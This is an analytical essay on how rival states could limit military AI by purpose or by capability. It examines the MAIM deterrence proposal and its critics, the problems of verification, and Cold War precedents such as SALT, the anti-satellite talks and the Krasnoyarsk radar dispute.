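# Purpose-Based and Capability-Based Limits on Military AI

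## The problem of deciding which military AI to tolerate

Armed forces and intelligence services use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognize targets, sort satellite images, plan operations, and defend or attack computer networks. Rival states tolerate most of these uses, much as they tolerate each other's radars and staff colleges. They worry more that one state could use AI to build a lead so large that no one else could defend themselves against it. Limits on military AI are meant to prevent such a lead while still allowing ordinary military uses.

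Any purpose-based or capability-based limit on military AI needs a test for tolerated military AI, meaning military AI that a rival accepts without sabotage, attack or other reprisal. A purpose-based criterion depends on what an activity is for, whether its owner declares the purpose or a rival has to judge it. Such a rule would allow defence and intelligence but not a bid for dominance. A capability-based criterion depends on what a system can do, whatever its owner intends. The two criteria would give much the same answers if every military machine did one job, but they give different answers for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, civilian and military, with little or no retraining. For example, the model that writes a company's software can also help plan an air campaign.

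### A threat without a boundary

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The three argued that a great power would attack a rival's AI project before letting the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent superiority, and that a state expecting such an attack may decide not to seek that superiority. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. The threatened attacks escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and finally to wider hostilities.

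Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, argued that states would go that far because a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could quickly develop weapons that undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrent. In their example, American assurances that such a system had only peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

MAIM's threat covers "destabilizing" AI projects, yet Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also urge the same governments to adopt AI-enabled weapons and to bring AI into command and control, the systems through which commanders direct their forces. MAIM therefore can't be a threat against all military AI, and it needs a boundary between destabilizing projects and acceptable use. They ask states to make that distinction but don't specify it themselves.

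Their wording suggests more than one boundary. They describe the trigger as an aggressive bid for AI dominance, which is a purpose. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed presenting the scheme, also refers to purpose when it singles out projects "aiming for superintelligence". But according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the paper's appendix also lists critical capabilities, including expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja point to automated AI research, in which AI systems design and build their successors with little or no human work. Two military planners could read these descriptions carefully and draw up different lists of targets.

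Critics raised this problem early. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford pointed out that nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone knows which event calls for retaliation: a nuclear attack. AI development has no equivalent. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a co-author of an earlier critique from the research organization RAND, also criticizes the missing threshold and questions whether intelligence on a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

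Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive an attack would have to be. Courts also apply imprecise standards such as "reasonable". States can start with a vague line and make it more precise through negotiation.

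That point holds for deterrence in general, but the cyber example makes MAIM look more workable than it is. A power grid failure is obvious to everyone, but nobody outside a data centre notices when a model moves from helping with research to running it. Vagueness also causes problems for the uses that rivals are supposed to tolerate. A government that can't tell whether its planning software will draw an attack has good reason to hide it, and a rival would take a hidden military AI project for a bid for dominance.

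### Where a line can go

States have drawn lines around dangerous technology in four places, and each has a precedent.

States can decide which military AI to tolerate by its declared purpose. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, lets states without nuclear weapons produce fissile material if the work is peaceful and inspectors can check that it is. States can instead use a conduct rule, which limits acts that others can see. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession.

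A third option is to base limits on measured capability. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, regardless of their purpose. Finally, states can limit or monitor what goes into building a system. The executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. It set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump later revoked the order, but the idea of using an input threshold as a proxy for a capability limit has persisted.

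Inputs are the easiest of these to measure but the least closely tied to the dangers people fear. The number of computing operations, for example, is only loosely related to whether a model can break into a missile command network. Other red lines involve a similar tradeoff. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, one researcher observed that as a red line becomes more concrete, it corresponds less closely to the underlying risk. A conduct rule has a different drawback. Attacks are hard to mistake for anything else, but a state can respond only after the damage is done.

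When governments regulate AI at home, they mostly restrict how it is used. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 90 prohibitions on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes. About half of the use-based prohibitions are in binding law. The international debate over red lines for AI, by contrast, concentrates on capabilities.

A ban on a use may work well for lawmakers inside a legal system but badly for diplomats, whose agreements must hold between states that spy on each other. A regulator can demand a company's records, question its staff and fine it, but a state can do none of these things to a rival's defence ministry. Even in domestic law, only about half of the use-based prohibitions name a way of detecting violations.

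### Where civilian and military work look alike

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written at OpenAI, examines how much an outsider can tell about what a model is for. It looks at four points in the development of foundation models, the large models that serve as a base for many different applications: inputs, capabilities, use cases and deployment.

Inputs are the least useful basis for telling military AI from civilian AI. They consist of data, algorithms and computing power, and Hickey rates the chance of distinguishing military from civilian use as low for data, very low for algorithms, and low to medium for computing power. Computing power rates higher because it is physical. A large training run needs so much electricity and cooling that satellites and other sensors may detect it, which could help a rival to tell training from inference (running a finished model). It is harder to tell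 what the training is for. Battlefield equipment has to be rugged and secure, so it often needs different chips from those in a commercial data centre, but software that analyses reconnaissance data or helps with weapons research can run on much the same chips as civilian software.

Training data can reveal more about a model's purpose, at least late in development. Developers first train a model on a vast body of general material, which reveals little about their plans. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set for particular work, and a set full of satellite and sensor data on missile movements would leave less doubt about the model's purpose. But fine-tuning is cheap, so a state can train a model for civilian purposes and adapt it for military ones later.

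Once a model exists, it is hard to judge by what it can do, because general abilities have both civilian and military uses. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could also help with triage on a battlefield, and long-term planning is as useful to a business as to a general staff. Rivals can also badly misjudge how capable a model is. Intelligence services can estimate a missile's range, but a model's abilities come to light through testing, which Hickey notes armed forces usually do in secret.

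Military uses of a model are easier to distinguish once it is connected to a machine. Hickey rates distinguishability as high for hardware and gives the example of Aegis, an American missile defence system. By Hickey's account, Vladimir Putin supported a plan in 2009 to deploy Aegis in the Black Sea because the system would have been little use against Russian missiles. It could defend against Iran and do little else, which made its purpose clear. A general-purpose model would obscure that purpose, because software that can predict the path of a medium-range missile may be able to do the same for a long-range one, though the interceptors would still need changing.

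Deployment, the last of the four points, depends on how specialized the military version is. A drone has to carry its own computer and react at once, so its software differs from that of an office assistant in the cloud. Military planning and weapons development have no such constraints. Hickey also proposes measuring spillover by the ratio *y*/*x*, where *y* is the percentage improvement in military capabilities that results from an *x* percent improvement in civilian ones. The closer the ratio is to 1, the harder it is to tell the two sectors apart. In mid-2024 Hickey judged the ratio to be low, mainly because models were then too unreliable for many military jobs. It should rise as models become more reliable, so the 2024 judgment may be out of date.

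Hickey's framework separates civilian from military projects, but MAIM also requires states to tell acceptable military projects from destabilizing ones, and both may belong to the same defence ministry. A rival that is certain a data centre is military still doesn't know whether to attack it. The older distinction in security studies between offensive and defensive weapons doesn't help either. Hickey asks whether a state should interpret another state's computing resources as offensive or defensive, but a stock of chips is neither. Specialized hardware, the clue that worked best, is also missing from the military uses that matter most here, because intelligence analysis, planning and research all happen on ordinary servers.

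### What verification has to achieve

A limit on military AI is of little use between rivals if nobody can check compliance. As Wagman (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. To provide that confidence, verification must detect a breach before the violator benefits from it, without exposing secrets that the inspected state has good reason to keep.

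Timely warning is the requirement that AI makes hardest to meet. Breakout time is the time a state needs to turn a permitted activity into the forbidden result once it decides to. MIRI argues that MAIM leaves very little breakout time. Its example of an acceptable use is autonomous software development, and its example of a decisive advantage is a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. If a state can get from the first to the second quickly, a rival needs to see a great deal and react very fast. There may also be no single moment to react to, because a state could advance in steps so small that none seems worth a war, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

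Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections from rivals, so that they would not have to rely on espionage alone. MIRI finds this circular. State B threatens to attack if State A crosses a line, but B can't see whether A has crossed it without the inspections that the threat was meant to produce. MIRI suggests that B could avoid this problem by threatening targets that have no clear connection with dangerous AI work, but governments have every reason to resist that sort of blackmail. The objection is strongest against a regime that starts with no information about A's projects. Espionage already gives B some information, and B could base a first, crude threat on that.

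Secrecy is another problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the need for a computing system that every participant trusts and that can take sensitive measurements while giving all of them acceptable guarantees of transparency and security. Nobody has built one for this purpose. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) likewise lists, among the open technical problems, how countries could show each other that their AI systems have particular properties.

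Every arms control agreement involves a conflict between detecting violations and protecting secrets, but some technologies make the conflict much worse than others. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) explain the difference with two dimensions, one of which is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a permitted use of a technology from a forbidden one. They focused on telling civilian uses from military ones, and considered physical features, how much of their development the two uses share, how each is deployed, and how quickly an owner can convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, a rival has to inspect more closely to detect a violation.

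Integration is how widely a technology is used across a state's forces and economy. When integration is high, inspections are riskier for the state because they expose more. An inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to check for armed drones also learns about the production base for all the state's other military drones, and may learn trade secrets.

Put together, the two dimensions give four combinations:

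| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects. Rivals can spot violations from outside, and a closer look reveals little else. Example: long-range missiles from the 1970s on. | Modest prospects. Inspections would expose too much, but rivals can often manage without them or restrict them. Example: warships. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects. Rivals need intrusive inspections but can afford to accept them. Example: nuclear technology. | Worst prospects. Rivals need intrusive inspections and can't afford them. Example: cyber weapons. |

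Where violations are easy to spot, states can rely on their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools, which treaties call national technical means. But Vaynman and Volpe argue that signs of what a military AI system is for would lie deep in its code, and that states will resist showing the code because AI will be part of so many other weapons and products. They call this worst combination the "dead zone", and for technologies in it they advise managing behaviour rather than capabilities.

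This forecast deserves some caution because Vaynman and Volpe based their theory on a survey of 24 weapon technologies, from missiles to satellites, and deliberately left out technologies that only support or improve other weapons. AI is largely one of those, as they acknowledge when they call it an enabling technology. They also treat AI as a single technology, but a small program on a drone and a frontier model that fills several data centres may not belong in the same category, since rivals can at least find the data centres.

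### Two states and one model

Suppose State A runs a single general-purpose model in a few data centres. The model patches government networks, reads satellite images, plans military operations and speeds up AI research. State B knows where the data centres are and roughly how big they are, and it has to decide whether to tolerate them.

| What A uses the model for | What B fears | What A would refuse to show |
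|---|---|---|
| Patching government networks | A model that finds flaws to repair can find flaws to attack | The flaws that A has not yet repaired |
| Reading satellite images | A could track B's missile launchers well enough to strike first | What A's satellites can see and where they are looking |
| Planning operations | The same tool can plan a defence or an invasion | The plans, and the state of A's own forces |
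| Speeding up AI research | A could move to automated AI research and gain a lead that B can't close | Algorithms, training methods and the model itself |

Nothing on this list is plainly a bid for dominance, but B has reason to worry about even the most innocent item, patching. Patching protects A's networks from criminals and spies, including B's. If B loses access to those networks, it can no longer watch A's research and loses its best means of interfering with it. MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable to sabotage, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against hardening them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. A rival may be unable to tell routine security work from preparations for a breakout.

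Analysis of satellite images can also either reassure or threaten a state. Hickey expects foundation models to help states check compliance with treaties, since analysts already have more sensor data than they can read. B might even welcome a model that counts the missiles a treaty limits. It would not welcome one that follows mobile launchers from hour to hour, although both models use the same photographs and much of the same skill.

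B fears the research most. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, see the race for artificial general intelligence as driven by an expectation that the first state to get there will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. That expectation may be wrong, but B has to act before it knows. But *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that there is no discrete threshold for superintelligence at which a week's lead brings supremacy. The gap between the two sides is what counts. So B wants to know how good A's model is compared with its own, while checking A's model against a fixed capability ceiling would show only whether it exceeds a set level.

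A can also change what it uses its chips for without building anything. It could move most of them from analyzing satellite images to AI research over a weekend, and the buildings would look much the same from orbit. B's earlier estimate of A's intentions might then be useless, even if it was accurate when B made it.

Even an honest State A would refuse to let B's inspectors in, or would at least keep them away from nearly everything they wanted to see. The model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, fit into relatively small files, so one poorly supervised visit could let B copy the whole model. The plans, the images and the research are all processed in the same few buildings, so an inspector who came to ask about the research would be close to the war plans. B has also indicated that it may one day sabotage these data centres, so A would not want to show its inspectors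 the power supply and cooling.

Under a purpose-based criterion, B could accept the patching, the image analysis and perhaps the planning, and object only if the research became a bid for dominance. But B would have to know what the machines are doing from week to week, and A won't reveal this. Under a capability-based criterion, B would need to know only what the model can do, although finding this out takes tests, which require A's cooperation or a stolen copy of the model. This criterion would be much worse for A. Because one model does all four jobs, a capability limit low enough to stop the dangerous research would also deprive A of its network defence and image analysis, unless a weaker model could do them nearly as well.

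## Cold War missiles, satellites and radars

American and Soviet negotiators faced State B's problem long before general-purpose models existed. A rocket could carry a satellite or a warhead. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and a large radar could track satellites or incoming missiles. Between 1964 and 1989 the two governments learned to limit the rockets but failed to limit the spacecraft, and they argued for six years over one radar in Siberia.

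### Twenty-four technologies

These disputes are part of a longer record that Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compiled in *Dual Use Deception* to test their theory that arms control depends on distinguishability and integration. Scholars had no agreed list of military technologies, so Vaynman and Volpe made one covering anything that states in the modern era have used as a weapon or weapons platform. They checked it against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and against histories of failed talks.

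Five of the 24 technologies changed so much that the study counts each as two episodes, before and after the change, for a total of 29. It scored each episode's distinguishability as high or low. It also scored integration as high or low, separately for military and civilian use, based on how many jobs the technology does and how cheap it is to develop and deploy. The study then examined what negotiators agreed, how the parties planned to verify it, and whether concerns about detection or secrecy had narrowed their options.

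| | Episodes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish, low integration** | 2: long-range rockets from 1970; space technology from 1957 to 1970 | Agreements on both |
| **Easy to distinguish, high integration** | 16, including warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles, artillery and machine guns | Agreements on 13, with no inspections or restricted ones. For the other 3, victors imposed limits on defeated states |
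| **Hard to distinguish, low integration** | 6: nuclear, chemical and early biological technology; rockets before 1970; early firearms; hypersonic vehicles | Agreements on the nuclear, chemical and early biological cases. A failed attempt on rockets. No agreements on the other 2 |
| **Hard to distinguish, high integration** | 5: cyber weapons; drones from 2006; motor vehicles; space technology from 1970; biotechnology from 1953 | One agreement, with no way to verify it |

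For weapons that are easy to recognize but found everywhere, states mostly either did without inspections or restricted them. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers without inspections. A battleship's heavy guns, thick armour and one-off construction made it recognizable while it was still in the shipyard. Where weapons were small or mobile enough to hide, states allowed limited inspections. Under the Korean armistice, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry. The INF Treaty provided for very intrusive inspections but ended them after a set period, because both governments worried about what else the inspectors would see.

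Only one of the five hardest cases produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. States banned the weapons but could not agree on how to verify compliance, so Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as moderate support for their theory rather than as a counterexample.

By their own scoring, 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support the theory, one gives moderate support, five are neutral and none counts against it. That record seems a little too favorable. The theory predicts only "modest" prospects when a technology is hard to distinguish but little used, so both the success of nuclear inspections and the failure of the 1964 missile talks count as strong support. Motor vehicles also count as strong support, but the table of results mentions no attempt to limit them, though it notes that states considered limits on drones and cyber weapons. If no state wanted a treaty on motor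 vehicles, verification problems can't explain why there wasn't one.

The coding also involves judgement calls. Chemical technology and biotechnology since 1953 get identical scores because, for both, military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, armed forces make little use of the technology, and the civilian economy uses it widely. Yet biotechnology is classed among the hardest cases and chemical technology isn't, on the grounds that chemical weapons have only a niche military role. If the two were classed together, the "dead zone" would contain a treaty with intrusive inspections, and the theory's pessimism would have less support. AI would remain a hard case either way, since armed forces use it as widely as companies do.

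The easiest category contains only two episodes, and both exist because Vaynman and Volpe split a technology's history at 1970. Rockets enter the category just before the first big missile agreement, while space technology leaves it shortly after the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Knowing how the talks turned out could have influenced where they put the breaks, but American intelligence analysts described the same changes at the time. Their estimates, now declassified, are the best evidence in the study.

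Vaynman and Volpe excluded enabling technologies such as electricity and propulsion partly because states would gain little from mutual restraint in them. They expected most of these technologies to fall in the category where arms control is hardest and to have no treaties, so including them would have made the theory look stronger. Rivals who fear a decisive lead through AI could gain a great deal from restraint, so the history of the excluded technologies isn't much of a guide to AI.

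### How missiles came to look different from space launchers

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. The United States could already observe a good deal by satellite. In a December 1962 estimate that Vaynman and Volpe quote, US intelligence reported that it had identified the major facilities of the Soviet space programme. But the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and missiles, so an analyst could find a launch pad and still not know whether it was part of the nuclear force.

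The Americans asked to inspect both missile and space-launch sites because an agreement that limited only missiles would have been easy to cheat on. A missile could pass as a space launcher until someone put a warhead on it. The Soviets refused the inspections, and the talks ended.

By the early 1970s, space launchers and missiles had diverged. Space launchers grew larger to lift heavier loads, kept using liquid fuel, and flew from well-known sites with a lot of equipment around them. From the late 1960s the Soviets put their missiles in hardened underground silos instead, and later on mobile launchers that had no civilian use. A 1971 American estimate distinguished the two programmes without difficulty.

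Once satellites could monitor missile sites, the Americans stopped asking for inspections. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a first agreement on missile launchers in 1972 and a second treaty in 1979. Both relied for verification on national technical means, such as satellites and radars. Hardened silos had no civilian use, so the two sides could count them without having to establish what each one was for.

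A state could have tried to cheat by keeping missiles on a space launch pad, but they would have been much less useful there. A silo helps a missile survive an attack, while a launch pad is exposed and its location is known. The visible difference was reliable because a state could hide it only by making its missiles less useful.

A freeze in 1964 would have locked in a large American lead, which was reason enough for Moscow to refuse, but the two arsenals were much closer to parity by 1972, when SALT succeeded. Parity made a deal more attractive but doesn't explain why the Americans dropped their demand for inspections. Some historians credit SALT's success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that analysts in 1971 attributed their new confidence to differences between the rockets and their launch facilities, not to better cameras. The satellites surely mattered more than Vaynman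 and Volpe allow, though, because those differences could reassure only a country that was able to photograph the launch facilities.

Space launchers and missiles came to differ because engineers wanted bigger launchers and generals wanted missiles that would survive an attack. Neither government had redesigned its rockets to make arms control easier, and other technologies might not develop the same way.

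### The Space Shuttle and the anti-satellite talks

In the 1960s American officials were confident that they could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon. A 1966 report on Soviet "bombs in orbit" concluded that Moscow would find it extremely difficult to conceal such a programme. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit but set up no inspections to check the ban, because the Americans expected to rely on their own intelligence.

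That confidence faded in the 1970s, when both countries turned to space stations and to craft that could manoeuvre close to another object and dock with it. Satellites had mainly served nuclear strategy and scientific prestige, but they now supported precision strikes and surveillance for conventional forces, and by the 1980s shipping companies and surveyors relied on them too. These changes made it more necessary to inspect satellites closely, but doing so would also reveal more sensitive information.

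In 1978 President Carter sought to negotiate a verifiable ban on anti-satellite capabilities. According to the American records that Vaynman and Volpe use, Soviet negotiators frequently asked for the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, which was due to fly in a few years. The Americans considered the Shuttle a civilian vehicle, but the Soviets saw it as a large, manoeuvrable craft that could approach their satellites, and some of them feared it could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow.

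The Americans defended the Shuttle by pointing to its purpose. A White House memorandum of May 1979 states that it would not serve as an anti-satellite system in any respect. But the Americans struggled to devise a way for the Soviets to check this, and they had the same suspicion about what Soviet satellites might be hiding. The negotiators never found a compromise between a capability-based ban, which would have covered the Shuttle as well as the weapons, and a purpose-based ban, which would have exempted it on the strength of an American promise.

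The talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, so the end of détente can't fully explain the stall. In June 1979 the same two governments had signed SALT II, which limited missiles they could recognize from orbit.

Moscow made new proposals in 1981 and 1982. In an April 1984 memorandum to President Reagan, Secretary of State George Shultz cited verification problems as the reason for rejecting such proposals. In a report to Congress a few days earlier, quoted by Vaynman and Volpe, the administration had argued that some systems built for other missions were inherently able to attack satellites, which "makes it impossible to verify compliance" with a comprehensive ban. Inspections might in principle have shown what a satellite could do, but the administration judged that the information they disclosed could create an unacceptable risk to American military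 and civilian space systems.

A third round, from 1987 to 1989, ended the same way. American officials said a ban would need on-site inspections and international observers, then decided they couldn't accept them. In the same years they negotiated detailed inspections for the INF Treaty and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), so they didn't object to inspections on principle.

Governments sometimes blame verification when they reject treaties they don't want. The Reagan administration was developing its own anti-satellite missile, which it fired at an old American satellite in 1985, so the Carter papers are more persuasive than the 1984 report. Carter's officials wanted a ban, but in August 1977 they said privately that verifying compliance would be extremely difficult. Some states have since pledged not to carry out destructive anti-satellite tests, without restricting the weapons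 themselves.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. Each side feared that the other might shield its whole territory and then feel free to strike first. The treaty and a later protocol limited each side to one defended area, around either its capital or a missile field.

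Such a defence needs interceptors and radars, and the negotiators worried most about the radars. A large phased-array radar steers its beam electronically instead of turning a dish, so it can follow many objects at once. Because these radars take years to build, a state that wanted a nationwide defence would have to start with them, and its rival would see them going up. In *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, a White House paper sent to Reagan in July 1988, Powell reported that the government's legal and policy experts all agreed that the radar limits were essential because construction gave years of warning. Without the limits, a state with its radars already in place could have broken out by adding interceptors alone, which would have left its rival less time to react.

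The rules themselves are in the treaty and in the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) that the delegations attached to it. One of these statements set a capability limit on phased-array radars, using a measure called potential:

*potential = mean emitted power (in watts) × antenna area (in square metres)*

Apart from listed exceptions, neither side could deploy a phased-array radar with a potential above three million watt-square metres. The delegations had assigned the same value to the smaller of the two large radars allowed at a missile-field site. The limit is low enough that a 1,200-square-metre antenna, the size of the transmitter on the Soviet Daryal radars, reaches it at a mean power of 2,500 watts, about what an electric kettle uses.

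As one exception, early-warning radars could exceed the limit, but only if they were on the edge of the country and faced outward. The location largely showed what a radar was for, because a radar there can detect an attack early but is badly placed to guide interceptors over the territory behind it and is easy for an enemy to reach.

The negotiators also considered how radars were used. The treaty forbade testing ordinary radars "in an ABM mode", which the American delegation said would include, for example, using a radar to measure a test warhead during re-entry. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* set out a later understanding that used similar tests. It let the parties put smaller phased-array radars anywhere for instrumentation and other permitted purposes, provided the radars stayed within the power limit and took no measurements of strategic missiles in flight. What was deployed around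 a radar could matter too. In 1970 the Americans had warned that they would object if the Soviets put more air defence missiles around existing Soviet early-warning radars, because those radars could already track warheads at great distances.

The most troublesome exception to the limit of three million was for radars deployed "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space" or for checking treaty compliance. The exception had a sensible motive, since both countries needed big radars to track satellites. But it also let either country escape the limits on a radar's power, location and direction by declaring one of these purposes.

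Soviet engineers had never kept early warning and space tracking apart. Podvig (2002) shows in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that, in their first generation of these radars, the early-warning model was a modified version of the space-tracking one, with the same antenna size and wavelength range. Western analysts called both Hen House. A 1972 Soviet plan then called for the whole network to do both jobs. The treaty therefore based an exemption on a distinction that the Soviet Union didn't make in practice.

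In the summer of 1983 an American satellite on a routine sweep photographed a huge radar under construction in the Soviet Union, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983). It stood near Yeniseysk in the Krasnoyarsk region of Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. Podvig thinks the station would certainly have tracked satellites as well, so the claim wasn't simply false. During the anti-satellite talks, Washington had pointed to the Shuttle's peaceful purpose, while Moscow had pointed to what it could do. In the dispute over the radar, Moscow argued from purpose and Washington from capability.

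The U.S. government had to show what the radar was for without going inside, so it relied on what could be seen from outside. The antenna faced north-east across Siberia and covered the last gap in Soviet early warning. *Krasnoyarsk radar*, a 1985 article in the Christian Science Monitor, called that direction ideal for closing the gap and not very useful for tracking satellites. The station was the same type as the Daryal early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala. Reagan (1984) told Congress in January of that year that the radar "almost certainly" violated the treaty because of its siting, orientation and capability. The U.S. government's next report called the radar a violation without that qualification.

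People outside the administration could check much of this. *Radar Violation*, a letter to the Los Angeles Times from a colleague of Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation at the treaty talks, describes a 1984 article in which Smith and three other prominent defenders of the treaty called the radar a violation. *The World* (1987), in the same newspaper, reports that Jane's Defence Weekly published a picture that April from a Swedish commercial satellite service that appeared to support the American case. The argument hardly depended on the radar's electronics, which were the secret part.

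Americans still disagreed about what the radar was for. Reagan (1987), in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, judged that it was primarily for detecting and tracking missiles, and worried that it might be part of a nationwide defence. Twenty senators went further and argued that it was probably meant to direct interceptors in battle. They pointed out that the inland site was close to Soviet missile fields and reduced warning time by at least six minutes, which was strange for an early-warning radar. But after the Soviets let members of Congress tour the site in 1987, *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* in the Los Angeles Times described the radar as underpowered, easy to blind and the wrong kind for satellites.

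The design evidence was strong enough to reject the declared purpose, but it couldn't establish which military purpose was the real one. This mattered because the treaty expressly allowed early warning at the border, where it was stabilizing, but was meant to prevent either side from directing a nationwide defence. Rivals would face the same question about a military AI project.

Later history supports the view that the Krasnoyarsk radar was meant for early warning. Podvig describes it as part of a warning network that the Soviet government approved in 1979, and Russia put a new early-warning radar into service at Yeniseysk in 2017, long after the ABM Treaty had ended. Closing the gap in warning coverage also offered little military gain. By Podvig's account, the only American missiles that could have exploited the gap were on submarines in the Pacific, and they were too weak against hardened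 targets to be likely first-strike weapons.

Soviet officials knew their case was weak. In an internal note of December 1986, Katayev (1986), an arms control specialist on the Central Committee staff, admitted that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward, to cover a missile threat from the north-east. He added that the Americans had disputed numerous explanations about monitoring space.

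A year later the Soviet leadership was looking for a trade. In *Considerations on Issues Relating to "Violations" of the ABM Treaty*, Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues (1987) barely relied on the space-tracking explanation. They pointed instead to new American phased-array radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain, which were outside American territory, although the treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's own territory. Washington described these as modernized versions of older stations. The Soviet officials suggested that both sides mothball their radars or pause construction. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years. The dispute over Thule shows that countries can also disagree about how a location rule applies, even when nobody disputes where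 the radars are.

The U.S. government was certain that the Soviet radar violated the ABM Treaty but unsure how to respond. Reagan's advisers split over whether to declare a "material breach", which under international law would have let the United States suspend parts of the treaty. Powell noted that no agency had proposed suspending anything, and some officials feared that a declaration without further action would look weak. The government instead used new arms agreements as leverage. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), it insisted that the radar made agreements on strategic weapons and space defences impossible until the Soviets took it down, and that a freeze on construction would not be enough.

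In a speech in Krasnoyarsk in September 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev then offered to bring the station's use into line with the official Soviet account by turning it over to an international space agency for research. *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* in the Los Angeles Times reported that Washington rejected the offer. The transfer would have changed the radar's purpose but not its power or the direction it faced, and the Soviet Union could have taken the station back.

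Moscow agreed in September 1989 to demolish the station. The following month Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told the Soviet parliament that the station was an open violation of the treaty and that the leadership had taken four years to sort it out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The facts had been clear from the building's shape and position by 1984 or 1985, but the dispute was settled only after pressure over other treaties, under a Soviet leader who wanted those treaties.

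Without the exemption for space tracking, an inland radar above the power limit would have been illegal whatever its purpose. Because of the exemption, Washington had to prove what the radar was for, and Moscow could keep denying it for six years while the building went up. Washington was lucky that so much can be learned from a radar of this kind, since its face is part of the building and always points the same way. State A's chips have no fixed direction from which to infer their use.

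### Aircraft that show their role

Capability limits also gave the negotiators trouble. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if it differed from existing types by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the load a missile can carry), or if it had a different number of stages or type of fuel. The Soviets maintained that a missile they had tested, which the Americans called the SS-X-25, was not a new type. They also encrypted some of the radio signals that missiles send back during tests. Rivals relied on those signals to work out what a missile could do, so hiding them made the precise limits less useful. Reagan called the missile a probable violation but admitted that the evidence was somewhat ambiguous.

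A missile with a single warhead might have enough spare lifting power to carry several, and its owner could add them quickly in a crisis. The SALT II treaty therefore required the warhead section of an existing single-warhead missile with the relevant upper stage to weigh at least half of the missile's throw-weight. This left so little spare capacity that the missile was hard to convert, so breaking out of the treaty's limits would take longer.

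Aircraft posed a similar problem. SALT II limited heavy bombers and counted those carrying long-range cruise missiles under a tighter ceiling as well. But the same airframe can serve as a bomber, a tanker or a patrol aircraft, and a B-52 looks much the same with or without cruise missiles. Relying on each side to declare its aircraft's roles would have invited disputes like the one over the stated purpose of the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk.

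The negotiators asked for "functionally related observable differences" instead. The treaty defined these as visible features that indicate whether an aircraft can perform a given mission, such as that of a heavy bomber or a cruise missile carrier, and it required that each side be able to verify them by national technical means. For example, an aircraft without bomb bay doors is poorly suited to bombing, whatever its owner intends. A side that wanted to exempt a variant of a bomber from the limits had to build visible evidence into the aircraft. Under the radar exemption, a side had only to name a purpose, and the other side had to disprove it.

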